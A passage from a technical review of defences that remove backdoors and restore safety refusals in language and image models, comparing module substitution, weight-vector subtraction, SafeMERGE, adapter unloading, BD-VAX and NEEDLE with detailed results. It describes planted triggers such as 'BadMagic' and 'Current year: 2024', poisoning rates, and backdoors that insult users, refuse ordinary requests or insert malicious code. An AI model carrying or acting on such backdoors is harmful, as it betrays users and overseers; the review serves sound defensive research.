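*Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares its own results with those published for Fine-mixing on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. With rare words as the trigger, Fine-mixing left an attack success rate of 12% in BERT-base and 18% in RoBERTa-base, two small language models. With a whole sentence as the trigger, it left 32% and 36%. Clean accuracy was about 90% in BERT-base and 86% in RoBERTa-base. The comparison doesn't include the attack success rates before the defence. Tong and colleagues copied the Fine-mixing figures from the original paper because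 the method's code was not public.

Plain averaging does worse when the defender has only one other model. Arora and colleagues proposed in 2024 to average a backdoored model with several other models, reasoning that different models are unlikely to share a backdoor. When Tong and colleagues averaged with only one, the ASR stayed between 56% and 84% on film-review sentiment and between 78% and 98% on AG News, while accuracy barely fell. They point out that merging methods aim to preserve what each model has learned, which includes the backdoor.

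### Replacing modules from a proxy

Tong and colleagues instead propose Guided Module Substitution. They consider a defender who has trained a model on data of doubtful origin and discovers after deployment that it may have a backdoor. The defender has the model's weights, at least a small part of the training data and one proxy model, but doesn't know the trigger.

To compare possible substitutions, the defender needs rough estimates of both accuracy and the ASR. A random sample of the training data serves as the clean set, even though some of it may contain the trigger. For the poisoned set, the defender takes the examples on which the model is most confident, because backdoored models tend to be unusually confident on poisoned inputs. With the default settings, each candidate model receives the score

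0.6 × fall in ASR + 0.4 × (1 − fall in accuracy).

A substitution that lowers the ASR from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 96% to 92% scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.954. One that lowers the ASR only to 60% and leaves accuracy unchanged scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64.

Each layer has six modules, four in the attention block and two in the MLP block. A 12-layer model therefore allows 2⁷² combinations, far too many to test. The search takes a shortcut:

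1. Replace every module with the proxy's version.
2. Try restoring the original weights for one type of module in all the selected layers, or for all the selected modules in one layer.
3. Keep whichever restoration gives the highest score, and repeat.
4. Stop after five rounds without a new best score, and return the best model found.

Starting with everything replaced makes sense for a backdoor with redundant copies, because a search that replaced one layer at a time could miss it. The whole search took four minutes on one graphics processor for a 24-layer model.

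The table gives the results for RoBERTa-large on film-review sentiment, with a proxy trained on a different set of film reviews. The researchers had poisoned 20% of the training data.

| Trigger | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored | ASR, averaged with proxy | ASR, modules replaced | Accuracy, backdoored → modules replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 4.1% | 100% | 84.4% | 4.5% | 96.0% → 91.6% |
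| Inserted sentence | 2.2% | 100% | 60.1% | 1.9% | 96.3% → 92.5% |
| Synonyms | 12.8% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 9.7% | 95.4% → 91.7% |
| Rewritten grammar | 16.5% | 96.5% | 56.2% | 10.4% | 95.7% → 91.2% |

Substitution reached or nearly reached the clean model's rate for all four triggers, at a cost of about four points of accuracy.

The value of substitution also depends on how much better the repaired model is than the proxy alone. Here the proxy already scored 89.1% and had no backdoor, so substitution gained only two to three points over it. On a test of offensive tweets, substitution gained almost nothing. The gain was much larger on AG News, where the proxy scored 70.2% and the repaired models scored between 90% and 93%. The ASR there fell from nearly 100% to between 2.4% and 6.5%.

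A proxy with its own backdoor still worked if the attack or the trigger was different. When both models had the same attack and trigger, the ASR stayed at 100%, because the defender was replacing one copy of the backdoor with another. This could happen in practice if the two developers trained on the same poisoned data.

The method tolerated a surprising amount of poisoning in the supposedly clean data used for scoring. On film reviews, it still worked when 90% of these examples were poisoned. On AG News, it worked at 70% but failed at 80%, leaving an ASR of 99.75%. At that point most of the examples have the attacker's label, so removing the backdoor lowers the measured accuracy and the search avoids it.

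Tong and colleagues also retrained the repaired models on 0.1% of the poisoned training data. This raised the ASR from 3.8% to 11.9% in the model repaired by module substitution, from 4.1% to 9.5% in a clean control, and from 84.4% to 98.2% in the averaged model. Replacing whole modules therefore left little that made the backdoor easier to relearn, at least in this test.

### Subtracting a vector learned from the trigger

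A defender who knows the trigger can estimate the backdoor's part of the weight difference without the base model. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, do this by first making the backdoor stronger. They take a backdoored model and train it further on pictures that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label. Then they subtract the resulting change:

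τ = weights after the extra training − backdoored weights

edited weights = backdoored weights − ατ

If the extra training moves a weight from 0.9 to 0.95, τ for that weight is 0.05, and with α = 2 the edited value is 0.8. Weights that the extra training doesn't move stay as they were. The defender chooses α by trying several values and measuring the results on a small validation set.

The method assumes that the model's behaviour separates along with its weights. Let τ_c be the part of the weight difference that serves the ordinary task and τ_t the part that serves the trigger. The assumption, which the researchers call weight disentanglement, is that

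- on clean pictures, base + τ_c + τ_t behaves like base + τ_c
- on triggered pictures, base + τ_c + τ_t behaves like base + τ_t

To test it, Abdelraheem and colleagues scaled τ until subtracting it reduced the ASR to zero, and took the rest of the weight difference as τ_c. The two parts add up to the full difference by definition, so the researchers had to show that each part affected only its own kind of picture. Over a wide range of strengths, the combined model and the separate ones mostly agreed. This check uses the base model, but the repair doesn't.

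#### Results when the trigger is known

The experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the first set, the researchers fine-tuned only the part that processes images, using three classification datasets with 3% of the training images poisoned. The triggers were a small patch, a faint noise pattern over the whole image and a slight warping. Each repair used 2,000 triggered examples. In all nine combinations of dataset and trigger, the ASR fell from 91–100% to less than 2%, and the edited models kept 96% to 97% of their clean accuracy on average.

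That figure includes accuracy that CLIP already had before fine-tuning. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, CLIP began at 59.6%. Fine-tuning with the patch backdoor raised this to 67.2%, and the repair lowered it to 63.9%. The repaired model kept 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy but only 56% of the gain from fine-tuning. Across the nine combinations, repaired models kept between 56% and 96% of the gain. The trigger vector evidently also contained some of the useful training.

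The vectors also worked on other models with the same attack. Abdelraheem and colleagues subtracted the ImageNet vectors from models trained on two other datasets. In CIFAR-100, where the trigger had the same target label, the ASR fell to 0.5% or less. In SUN397, a collection of scenes, the trigger had a different target label, and the ASR still fell to between 1% and 5%. Part of each vector must therefore be specific to the trigger rather than to the attacker's label. But for the noise pattern, subtracting the vector also removed nearly all the accuracy gained from fine-tuning on SUN397, which fell from 74.8% to 62.9%, compared with CLIP's 61.5% before fine-tuning.

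#### Results when the trigger is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct one. Abdelraheem and colleagues used DECREE, which looks for the smallest pattern that makes a model produce similar outputs for any picture. They added the pattern to clean pictures, treated the label the model gave most readily as the attacker's target, and trained the trigger vector on these examples.

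The defender can measure the success of the reconstructed trigger but not of the real one. In these experiments, the real trigger kept weakening after the reconstructed one had stopped working. The researchers therefore kept increasing α, usually for ten more steps, unless clean accuracy fell below a preset limit.

For this test they planted the backdoors in the whole CLIP model, using 500,000 captioned pictures. The table compares the smaller of two versions with CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean captioned pictures. Each cell shows the ASR followed by clean accuracy on ImageNet.

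| Trigger | Backdoored | Vector from the real trigger | Vector from a reconstructed trigger | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 84.5%, 61.7% | 0.4%, 59.3% | 0.3%, 60.3% | 4.1%, 51.4% |
| Noise pattern | 99.7%, 61.4% | <0.1%, 60.5% | 0.9%, 55.6% | <0.1%, 51.0% |
| Warping | 93.1%, 61.3% | <0.1%, 60.1% | 0.6%, 56.9% | <0.1%, 51.1% |

Subtraction preserved more accuracy than CleanCLIP in every reported comparison, even with a reconstructed trigger. On the larger version of CLIP, subtraction with the reconstructed trigger still left the patch attack with a success rate of 15.3%. The researchers had allowed this model to lose only 2% of its accuracy, compared with 10% for the smaller one, and the tighter limit may have stopped the edit too early.

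The fourth attack, BadCLIP, uses a patch optimised to resist defences. Subtracting a vector derived from the real trigger reduced its ASR in the larger model from nearly 100% to 0.1%, whereas CleanCLIP left it at 73.6%. But DECREE can't detect this backdoor, so a defender without the trigger would have no vector to subtract.

Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to get the triggered examples wrong, did about as well when the researchers stopped it after one or two passes over the data, but further training often destroyed clean accuracy. Gradient ascent can keep raising the loss indefinitely, which can move the weights almost anywhere. The trigger vector comes from training that lowers the loss, so it tends to settle, and the defender can choose how much of it to subtract. With a reconstructed trigger for the noise pattern, gradient ascent left an attack success rate (ASR) of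 76.4%, compared with 0.9% for subtraction.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Pruning can weaken harmful answers but can't restore refusals that fine-tuning has overwritten. Moving the weights towards those of a model that still refuses might restore them. Fully reverting to that model would lose the skill learned in fine-tuning, so most methods try to identify the part of the update that conflicts with safety.

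Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) compares an adapter's update in each layer with a direction obtained from safety training, and projects the update onto that direction in the layers where the two conflict. SafeMERGE (Djuhera et al., 2025) also works layer by layer, but it mixes a layer with the same layer of a safety-trained model if fine-tuning has moved it too far from the safety direction.

An owner can also try to restore safety by adding to the fine-tuned model's weights instead of subtracting from them. In the version Seth and colleagues tested, the safety vector is the weight difference between the original chat model and a copy trained further on human preferences, and a fraction α of it is added to the fine-tuned model. The weight difference from fine-tuning stays in place, and the safety vector is meant to outweigh its effect on refusals.

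#### A medical assistant

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations. None of the data was intended to be harmful, but the model began to answer some illicit requests, such as questions about how to synthesise illegal substances. They then tried three repairs with SafeTune, their software library for comparing repair methods. HarmBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests, and MedMCQA is a multiple-choice medical exam.

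| Model | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Accuracy, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before medical fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After medical fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Safety vector, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA (another safety-vector method), α = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMERGE took 4.3 seconds and recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench and about 70% on AdvBench, without lowering medical accuracy. For example, when asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, the fine-tuned model repeated a stock sentence about regulations, while the repaired model refused directly.

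A safety vector that improves refusals in small amounts can break the model in large ones. In a separate run, the researchers added the whole vector instead of a fifth of it. Refusals fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing on a four-option exam. The owner therefore needs to test both safety and ability to find the right amount.

#### A comparison on the same models

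SafeTune also allows a comparison, under the same conditions, with methods that retrain the model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary mathematics, legal or programming data and measured the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. One retraining method, SafeGrad, repeats the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects safety. Another, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains the fine-tuned model to avoid harmful answers.

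| Model and fine-tuning data | Original | After fine-tuning | Safety vector | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 8B, programming | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3B, programming | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The safety vector did best after the mildest damage and fell short of the original refusal rate in the other three cases. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it still raised the refusal rate from 13.6% to 68.0%. It took seconds, whereas the other methods can take hours. SafeGrad has an advantage in this comparison because it starts again from the original model, which requires the fine-tuning data, while the other two methods have to repair the damaged model.

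The comparison does not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, so some of the rates near 99% could come from models that refuse too much. The researchers measured ability for the 8-billion-parameter model after the mathematics and legal fine-tunes. The model repaired with SafeGrad scored 8.9 points higher on mathematics problems than the damaged model, and Safe LoRA matched that gain. Another repair, SCRUB, reduced the score to zero.

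All the fine-tuning data in these experiments was ordinary, so the figures apply to accidental damage. A model that someone has deliberately trained on harmful answers may be harder to repair, since the training would have directly reinforced the new behaviour. Each result also comes from a single run.

A repair can also restore refusals of general harmful requests but leave most of the problem that matters most to the owner. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it stopped refusing requests designed to elicit unfair lending, and it used protected attributes such as sex or religion in 95.8% of its answers. Weight repair raised the general refusal rate to 93.5%, above the original, but the refusal rate on unfair lending requests rose only to 4.2%, and protected attributes still appeared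 in 91.7% of answers. The lending percentages are consistent with a set of 24 prompts, in which case each measure improved by one answer.

### When the behaviour is in a detachable adapter

If *W* is a table of base weights and *BA* is the product of a LoRA adapter's two small matrices, the model uses *W* + *BA*. Scaling the adapter down gives

*W* + (1 − λ)*BA*,

which is the mixing formula again. At λ = 1 the adapter is gone and only *W* remains. If a developer has merged the adapter into the main weights and kept neither the adapter nor the base, this option no longer exists.

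Konduru compared unloading an adapter with direct changes to the weights in two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The measure of recovery was

recoverability = 1 − *D*(base, model after reset) / *D*(base, model before reset),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ. A value of one means complete recovery and zero means none. Unloading the adapter scored one, and the directly changed models scored zero.

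Both scores, like Konduru's general argument, follow almost by definition. Unloading restores the original weights, so the divergence must be zero apart from rounding. For the directly changed models, Konduru kept no copy of the original weights and the reset recovered nothing, so the two divergences in the formula were equal. The comparison does not show that every approximate repair must fail, and one partly succeeded on the medical assistant.

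Konduru's results for partial resets are too doubtful to show how a partly removed adapter behaves. As the elimination rate increased, the reported divergence from the base model rose from about 0.01 to 18.6, then fell to 0.002 and finally to almost zero. This would mean that removing more of an adapter can sometimes move a model further from its base. But the same table gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 9.63, and this related measure cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Konduru also reports exact recovery from a rate of 0.6 onwards, which would be odd if the rate is the share of the adapter removed, because 40% of it would remain at 0.6.

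Unloading the adapter completely restores the base model, so further training has exactly the same effect as it would on the base. If a behaviour was only in the adapter, nothing remains to make relearning it easier, which a partial edit cannot guarantee.

Replacing selected adapter modules can keep some of the useful training that unloading the whole adapter would discard. Tong and colleagues planted backdoors in sentiment-classification adapters for Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters. They then replaced selected modules with those from a proxy adapter, which reduced the attack success rate from at least 95.9% to at most 16.4% and left accuracy between 91% and 95%. Clean models gave the attacker's label for up to 15.7% of the same triggered inputs, so most of the remaining attack successes were probably ordinary errors.

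## Reinitialising selected weights and retraining briefly

Reverting, mixing and module replacement usually need a second model to supply replacement values. An owner who has only the suspect model can prune or reinitialise weights instead. Pruning can leave neurons that no later training can revive, whereas brief retraining can make reinitialised neurons useful for the model's ordinary tasks.

### Why random values instead of zeros

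In Llama and similar models, an MLP neuron has three sets of weights. Two of them, *g* and *u*, read the layer's input *x*, and the third, *d*, writes the result back:

neuron's output = *d* × φ(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

If the owner zeroes all three sets of a neuron's weights, training never changes the neuron again. This is because the gradient for each set contains a factor from each of the other two, and those factors are zero. Random values give all three sets a gradient, so the neuron can learn something useful from the clean examples.

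A reset neuron's ability to learn is also a weakness, because later training can teach it the backdoor again, whereas a dead neuron can't relearn it. Sondej and colleagues found that removals lasted longest when they changed the weights that can switch a neuron off. This is an argument for setting weights to zero if the owner cares most about keeping the backdoor from returning.

### Resetting the top layers

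The simplest version reinitialises the last few layers and retrains the model. This leaves the basic language processing in the lower layers alone, but it can remove the backdoor only if the backdoor depends on the layers the owner resets. The backdoors that Lamparth and Reuel planted in GPT-2 relied mostly on early layers. The one that Li and Kim tested in Llama-2 still worked when MLP updates were removed from up to 11 consecutive blocks, including blocks at the top.

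Randomising the top layers would also do more damage than undoing their updates, because it would destroy what they learned before the poisoning. Each block of Llama-2-7B contains about 200 million weights, so resetting the top 12 blocks would erase about 2.4 billion, far more than brief retraining could restore. The backdoor might seem to disappear only because the model no longer wrote sensible text.

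A smaller reset spread over every layer avoids both problems, provided that the owner can tell which neurons to choose.

### How BD-VAX chooses the neurons

Li and Kim call their method BD-VAX, by analogy with a vaccine. The owner plants several invented backdoors in copies of the suspect model and records which neurons change each time. Li and Kim assume that the real backdoor uses many of the same neurons. The owner doesn't need the real trigger or a clean copy of the model.

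1. Take 500 ordinary instructions and answers. Make a poisoned copy of each by adding an invented trigger and changing the answer.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on the ordinary and poisoned examples together, and another on the ordinary examples alone.
3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's.
4. Repeat with new examples, triggers and answers until there are six pairs.
5. Score every MLP neuron, and select those with the highest scores in each layer.
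6. Reinitialise the weights of the selected neurons.
7. Fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples, going through them five times.

The subtraction in the third step gives

Δᵢ = poisoned copyᵢ − clean copyᵢ.

Suppose a weight is 0.90 in the suspect model, 1.02 in the poisoned copy and 0.93 in the clean copy. The two copies differ by 0.09. Both started from 0.90, so the subtraction removes the starting value, including whatever the original backdoor contributed to it. It also removes the 0.03 change from ordinary training, though probably not exactly, because the poisoned copy trains on twice as many examples.

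The score for neuron *j* rewards large changes that point in the same direction across pairs:

*s*ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ,ⱼ‖ + λ × [2/(*N*(*N* − 1))] Σ max(0, cos(Δᵢ,ⱼ, Δₗ,ⱼ)), with the second sum over all pairs *i* < *l*

Here *N* is the number of pairs of models, and Δᵢ,ⱼ is the list of changes to neuron *j*'s weights in pair *i*. The cosine is 1 when two lists of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and the formula counts negative cosines as 0. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01, so agreement can add at most 0.01 to a score. With two pairs, a neuron whose changes have an average size of 0.50 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.509. It ranks below a neuron whose changes have an average size of 0.52 and a negative cosine, which scores 0.520.

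The method reset 3% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 8% in the 13-billion-parameter version. In the smaller model, this is about 330 neurons in each of the 32 blocks, or roughly 130 million weights in total. B-TAP, by comparison, pruned at most 80,000 weights in a model of similar size.

Li and Kim also consider an owner who can change only a LoRA adapter. Here they zero the adapter's entries for the selected neurons, which are 35% of the neurons in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. The frozen base weights do not change, so in the terms used here this edit partially reverts the model to its base rather than reinitialising it.

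### Results on Llama 2 and other models

The main experiments tested two backdoor behaviours, insulting the user and refusing ordinary requests. Li and Kim planted each with five kinds of trigger, such as the word "BadMagic" at a random position or the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the five triggers, calculated from the individual results. The fine-tuning and fine-pruning columns refer to edits of the full model.

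| Model and behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | BD-VAX, full model | BD-VAX, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, insults | 28.2% | 29.2% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 13B, insults | 52.4% | 52.2% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 7B, refusals | 82.0% | 82.7% | 45.6% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| 13B, refusals | 87.7% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

The paper gives an average of 84.75% for the last model before any defence, but the five results for that model average 87.7%. The refusal backdoors are a better test than the insult backdoors, because the insult averages include some backdoors that hardly worked before any defence. Two of the five insult backdoors in the 7-billion-parameter model had initial success rates below 5%.

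On those, BD-VAX did far better than fine-pruning in the smaller model. BD-VAX left a substantial backdoor in the larger model, where the five rates after the reset ranged from 19% to 32%. Partially reverting the adapter worked better there than randomising neurons in the full model, but it also changed a much larger share of the neurons.

The fine-pruning baseline differs from the 2018 procedure, which ranked neurons by average activation. For the full model, Li and Kim scored each weight by combining its size with the size of its input. For the adapter, they picked neurons at random, which makes that baseline a useful control. After random selection and the same retraining, the refusal backdoors had an average ASR of 65% in the smaller model and 83% in the larger one, compared with 11% and 13% for BD-VAX. The choice of neurons seems to matter a great deal.

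The method also worked on other models. In Mistral-7B, resetting 8% of the MLP neurons and two attention heads reduced the average for insults from 57.8% to 3.6%. In two Code Llama models, a trigger made the models insert a malicious line into the programs they wrote. BD-VAX reduced the ASR from 67.4% to 2.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 76.3% to 3.2% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Fine-pruning left an ASR of 14.7% in the smaller model but nearly matched BD-VAX in the larger one, at 3.8%.

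#### The effect on ordinary tasks

For their main comparison of utility, Li and Kim used the backdoor in which "BadMagic" triggers insults. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Clean model | Backdoored | Fine-pruning | BD-VAX, full model | BD-VAX, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight language and reasoning tests | 66.3% | 62.8% | 66.3% | 64.6% | 66.5% |
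| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.0% | 13.6% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 20.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 46.4% | 46.7% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 46.8% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The poisoning had damaged this model's mathematics and conversation, and every repair in the table improved its conversation. Randomising neurons lowered general knowledge by about 2.7 points, while the adapter edit did not lower it, as one would expect, since random values erase a neuron's original training and reverting the neuron keeps it. Fine-pruning did slightly better than the full-model reset on the eight-test average and on general knowledge, but worse on mathematics and conversation. In the 13-billion-parameter model, BD-VAX kept scores close to the clean model's on everything except conversation, where the score was 5.9 against the clean model's 6.7.

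### What the brief retraining contributes

Retraining the full model at a learning rate of 0.00001, without resetting any weights, had almost no effect on the average ASR. The fall in ASR must therefore come mainly from the reset, or from the reset and the retraining together.

Adapter training had more effect, reducing the average for refusals in the smaller model from 82% to 52% without any edit. Li and Kim also examined CROW, a defence that fine-tunes a model while keeping its internal activations consistent from one layer to the next. Its developers had used a learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate Li and Kim chose for adapters. CROW worked much less well at more usual rates, and plain fine-tuning at 0.001 also weakened the backdoor considerably. Part of CROW's reported success therefore seems to come from its high learning rate.

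This agrees with Luong and Chen's analysis in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, which found that fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on clean data does little to remove a backdoor already in the underlying weights. One reason they give is that the adapter's changes are too weak compared with those weights. They also found that the changes align poorly with the directions that matter for the clean task and still overlap with directions sensitive to the trigger. A reset destroys the old weights before retraining, so clean training doesn't have to overcome them.

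A small update can also target the parts of the model that carry the backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel removed or modified backdoors by replacing whole modules with low-rank matrices built from the main patterns in the modules' activations. *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models* (Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) combines two ways of finding the modules to repair. Activation patching copies a module's activations from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Curvature analysis estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each module's weights. The method then applies a low-rank repair only to the most influential modules.

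The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with triggers at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt. Raftari and colleagues report that the repair substantially reduced malicious responses and preserved ordinary behaviour, but their abstract gives no figures, so it can't be used to rank the repair against BD-VAX. The result comes from a 1-billion-parameter model and may not hold for larger ones.

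### Which parts of BD-VAX matter

Using more invented backdoors improved the choice of neurons. For a refusal backdoor in the smaller Llama, the attack success rate after an adapter edit was 40.9% with one pair of models and 10.7% with six. The improvement was small beyond five pairs. Six pairs require 12 rounds of fine-tuning before the repair begins, so BD-VAX takes much more compute than ordinary pruning.

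Li and Kim then tested the two parts of the score separately on the same backdoor. Utility here is the average over ten tests.

| Score used to choose neurons | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0% | 56.6% |
| Size of the changes only | 10.3% | 58.9% |
| Agreement between changes only | 77.0% | 59.9% |
| Both | 10.7% | 59.4% |

The size of the changes accounts for nearly all of the removal. Adding agreement across the variants raised utility by about half a point and did not lower the ASR. This fits poorly with the vaccine analogy, in which the changes shared by all the variants are supposed to identify the backdoor. Using several variants still helps, but perhaps mostly because averaging over six pairs gives a steadier estimate of size than a single pair.

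For the insult backdoor in the smaller Llama, resetting more than 1% of the MLP neurons in the full model removed only a little more of the backdoor and lowered utility. Resetting 1% reduced the ASR from 59.3% to 6.0%, while resetting 3% reduced it to 2.5% and resetting 5% reduced it to 3.0%. Average utility on the ten tests was 58.6% after the 1% reset, 57.8% after the 3% reset and 56.2% after the 5% reset.

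Resetting 1% of neurons could remove a backdoor that survived the loss of MLP updates in 11 whole blocks. The reset affects every block, so no run of layers keeps all of its poisoned neurons. It also targets the neurons most likely to serve a backdoor, whereas undoing the updates in a range of blocks leaves all other blocks unchanged.

Li and Kim did not compare resetting neurons to random values with setting the same neurons to zero, so their results support their method for choosing neurons more strongly than they support reinitialisation itself. It is plausible that reset neurons recover useful functions, but a direct comparison is needed to show how much ability this preserves.

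#### How closely the invented backdoors must match the real one

The scores measure where a new backdoor would go, not the real backdoor, which the subtraction removes. In the paper's example, the real trigger makes the model write "You are stupid!", and the invented triggers make it write "You are garbage!" or "You are trash!". An owner who doesn't know what the real backdoor does could not choose such close imitations.

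Li and Kim tested how much this matters. They used invented backdoors that combined one kind of trigger with the insult behaviour to choose neurons, then tried the same selection against other backdoors in the smaller Llama.

| Real backdoor | No defence | Neurons chosen for this backdoor | Neurons chosen for the single-word insult backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, opening phrase | 13.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
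| Insults, false year | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insults, one of three triggers | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Insults, three triggers together | 60.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Refusals, single word | 98.8% | 7.5% | 84.3% |

The choice worked for new triggers but not for a new behaviour. Only the row with three triggers together is strong evidence that it works for new triggers, since the other three insult backdoors were weak from the start. The failure on refusals matters more in practice. BD-VAX doesn't require the trigger, but the owner needs a good idea of what the backdoor makes the model do, or has to repeat the procedure for every behaviour they suspect.

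### An independent test against a directional edit

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* tested BD-VAX on newer models and compared it with the paper's own edit, NEEDLE. NEEDLE involves no gradient training, but it assumes that the owner already knows the trigger and where to insert it.

#### How NEEDLE edits the weights

NEEDLE compares a layer's average activations on prompts with and without the trigger. After removing the part that merely follows the ordinary average, it scales the difference to length one. The result, *b*, is the backdoor direction. If *W* is the table through which the layer writes its output, the obvious edit subtracts everything the layer writes along *b*:

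*W*′ = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*)

The trouble is that *b* overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In a Gemma model with an insult backdoor, this edit raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions from 100 pairs of refused and answered requests, and takes *u* to be the part of *b* at right angles to all of them. The new edit is

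*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*)/‖*u*‖².

Suppose a layer has only two output numbers and writes (1, 1), with *b* = (0.6, 0.8) and a refusal direction of (1, 0). The obvious edit changes the output to (0.16, −0.12), which removes the backdoor component but also most of the refusal component. The new edit uses *u* = (0, 0.8) and changes the output to (1, −0.75). The backdoor component is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and the refusal component is still 1.

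The researchers edit layers 12 to 34 in order and fit a small correction after each one, because changes to earlier layers alter the later layers' inputs. In the Gemma model, the complete method reduced the increase in harmful answers from 14.0 points to 5.8.

#### How the two methods compared

The test used Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a secret key into programs. Each cell gives the ASR first with "BadMagic" as the trigger and then with a phrase stating a particular year. Before any defence, every ASR was at least 97.5%.

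| Behaviour | Gemma, BD-VAX | Gemma, NEEDLE | Qwen, BD-VAX | Qwen, NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 15.0%, 0.5% | 3.0%, 0.5% | 2.0%, 0.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% |
| Refusals | 96.5%, 71.5% | 0.0%, 6.5% | 54.5%, 3.0% | 11.5%, 15.5% |
| Secret key in code | 29.5%, 12.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 74.0%, 33.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

BD-VAX left an average ASR of 37.6% in Gemma and 27.8% in Qwen, compared with 1.7% and 5.0% for NEEDLE. It did well against insults and beat NEEDLE on one refusal backdoor in Qwen, but was unreliable elsewhere.

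Several differences between the tests may explain why BD-VAX did worse here than in its original paper. The researchers used invented behaviours that differed from the real ones, which is more realistic but had already caused a failure in Li and Kim's experiment. They also kept the 35% setting that Li and Kim had chosen for an adapter on Llama-2. Finally, they ran BD-VAX on adapters, where the original method sets entries to zero, so an owner can learn little from the test about randomising neurons in a full model.

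NEEDLE's access to the trigger is a large advantage, but it doesn't fully explain the results. Another defence in the comparison also used the trigger, fine-tuning on 100 prompts that contained it and had normal answers. This reduced the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less but left the code backdoors working at least 84% of the time. The defence's training prompts were general instructions, whereas NEEDLE estimated the direction for the code backdoors from programming requests. BD-VAX also had only general instructions, which may have put it at a disadvantage on code.

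| Average change after the edit | Gemma, BD-VAX | Gemma, NEEDLE | Qwen, BD-VAX | Qwen, NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, relative to the backdoored model | +1.6% | −0.5% | +3.9% | −0.7% |
| Harmful answers, percentage points | +6.5 | +4.0 | +1.4 | −3.7 |
| KL divergence on clean prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

BD-VAX improved general ability, probably because its clean retraining repaired some of the damage from the poisoning. It also changed the models' ordinary output much more, as measured by KL divergence. Safety results varied widely between backdoors, which is not visible in the averages. In Gemma, BD-VAX raised the share of harmful answers from 23% to 46% in one code model but reduced it from 64% to 44% in one of the insult models. NEEDLE's apparent safety gain in Qwen comes mostly from one model, where the share of harmful answers fell by 28.5 points. In the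 other five models, it rose by an average of 1.2 points.

NEEDLE also reduced the ASR to 5% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen, two 4-billion-parameter models in which the poisoning had changed all the weights. The researchers did not run BD-VAX on these models, so the reinitialising version of BD-VAX still lacks an independent test.

Neither team retrained its repaired models on poisoned examples. BD-VAX's final training stage uses only clean examples, so a low ASR afterwards doesn't show how the reset neurons would respond to new poisoning. NEEDLE leaves the first eleven layers unchanged, and these may still detect the trigger. Further training might then only need to restore the later layers' response to it.

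## Backdoors that return after a few poisoned examples

Min and colleagues trained repaired image classifiers on a handful of poisoned pictures, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) again. In most cases the backdoor returned almost completely. BD-VAX and NEEDLE were not tested this way.

### Retraining repaired image classifiers

Min and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public benchmark with standard versions of many attacks and defences. They planted four kinds of backdoor:

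- BadNet puts a small checkerboard patch in the corner of a picture.
- Blended mixes faint noise into the whole picture.
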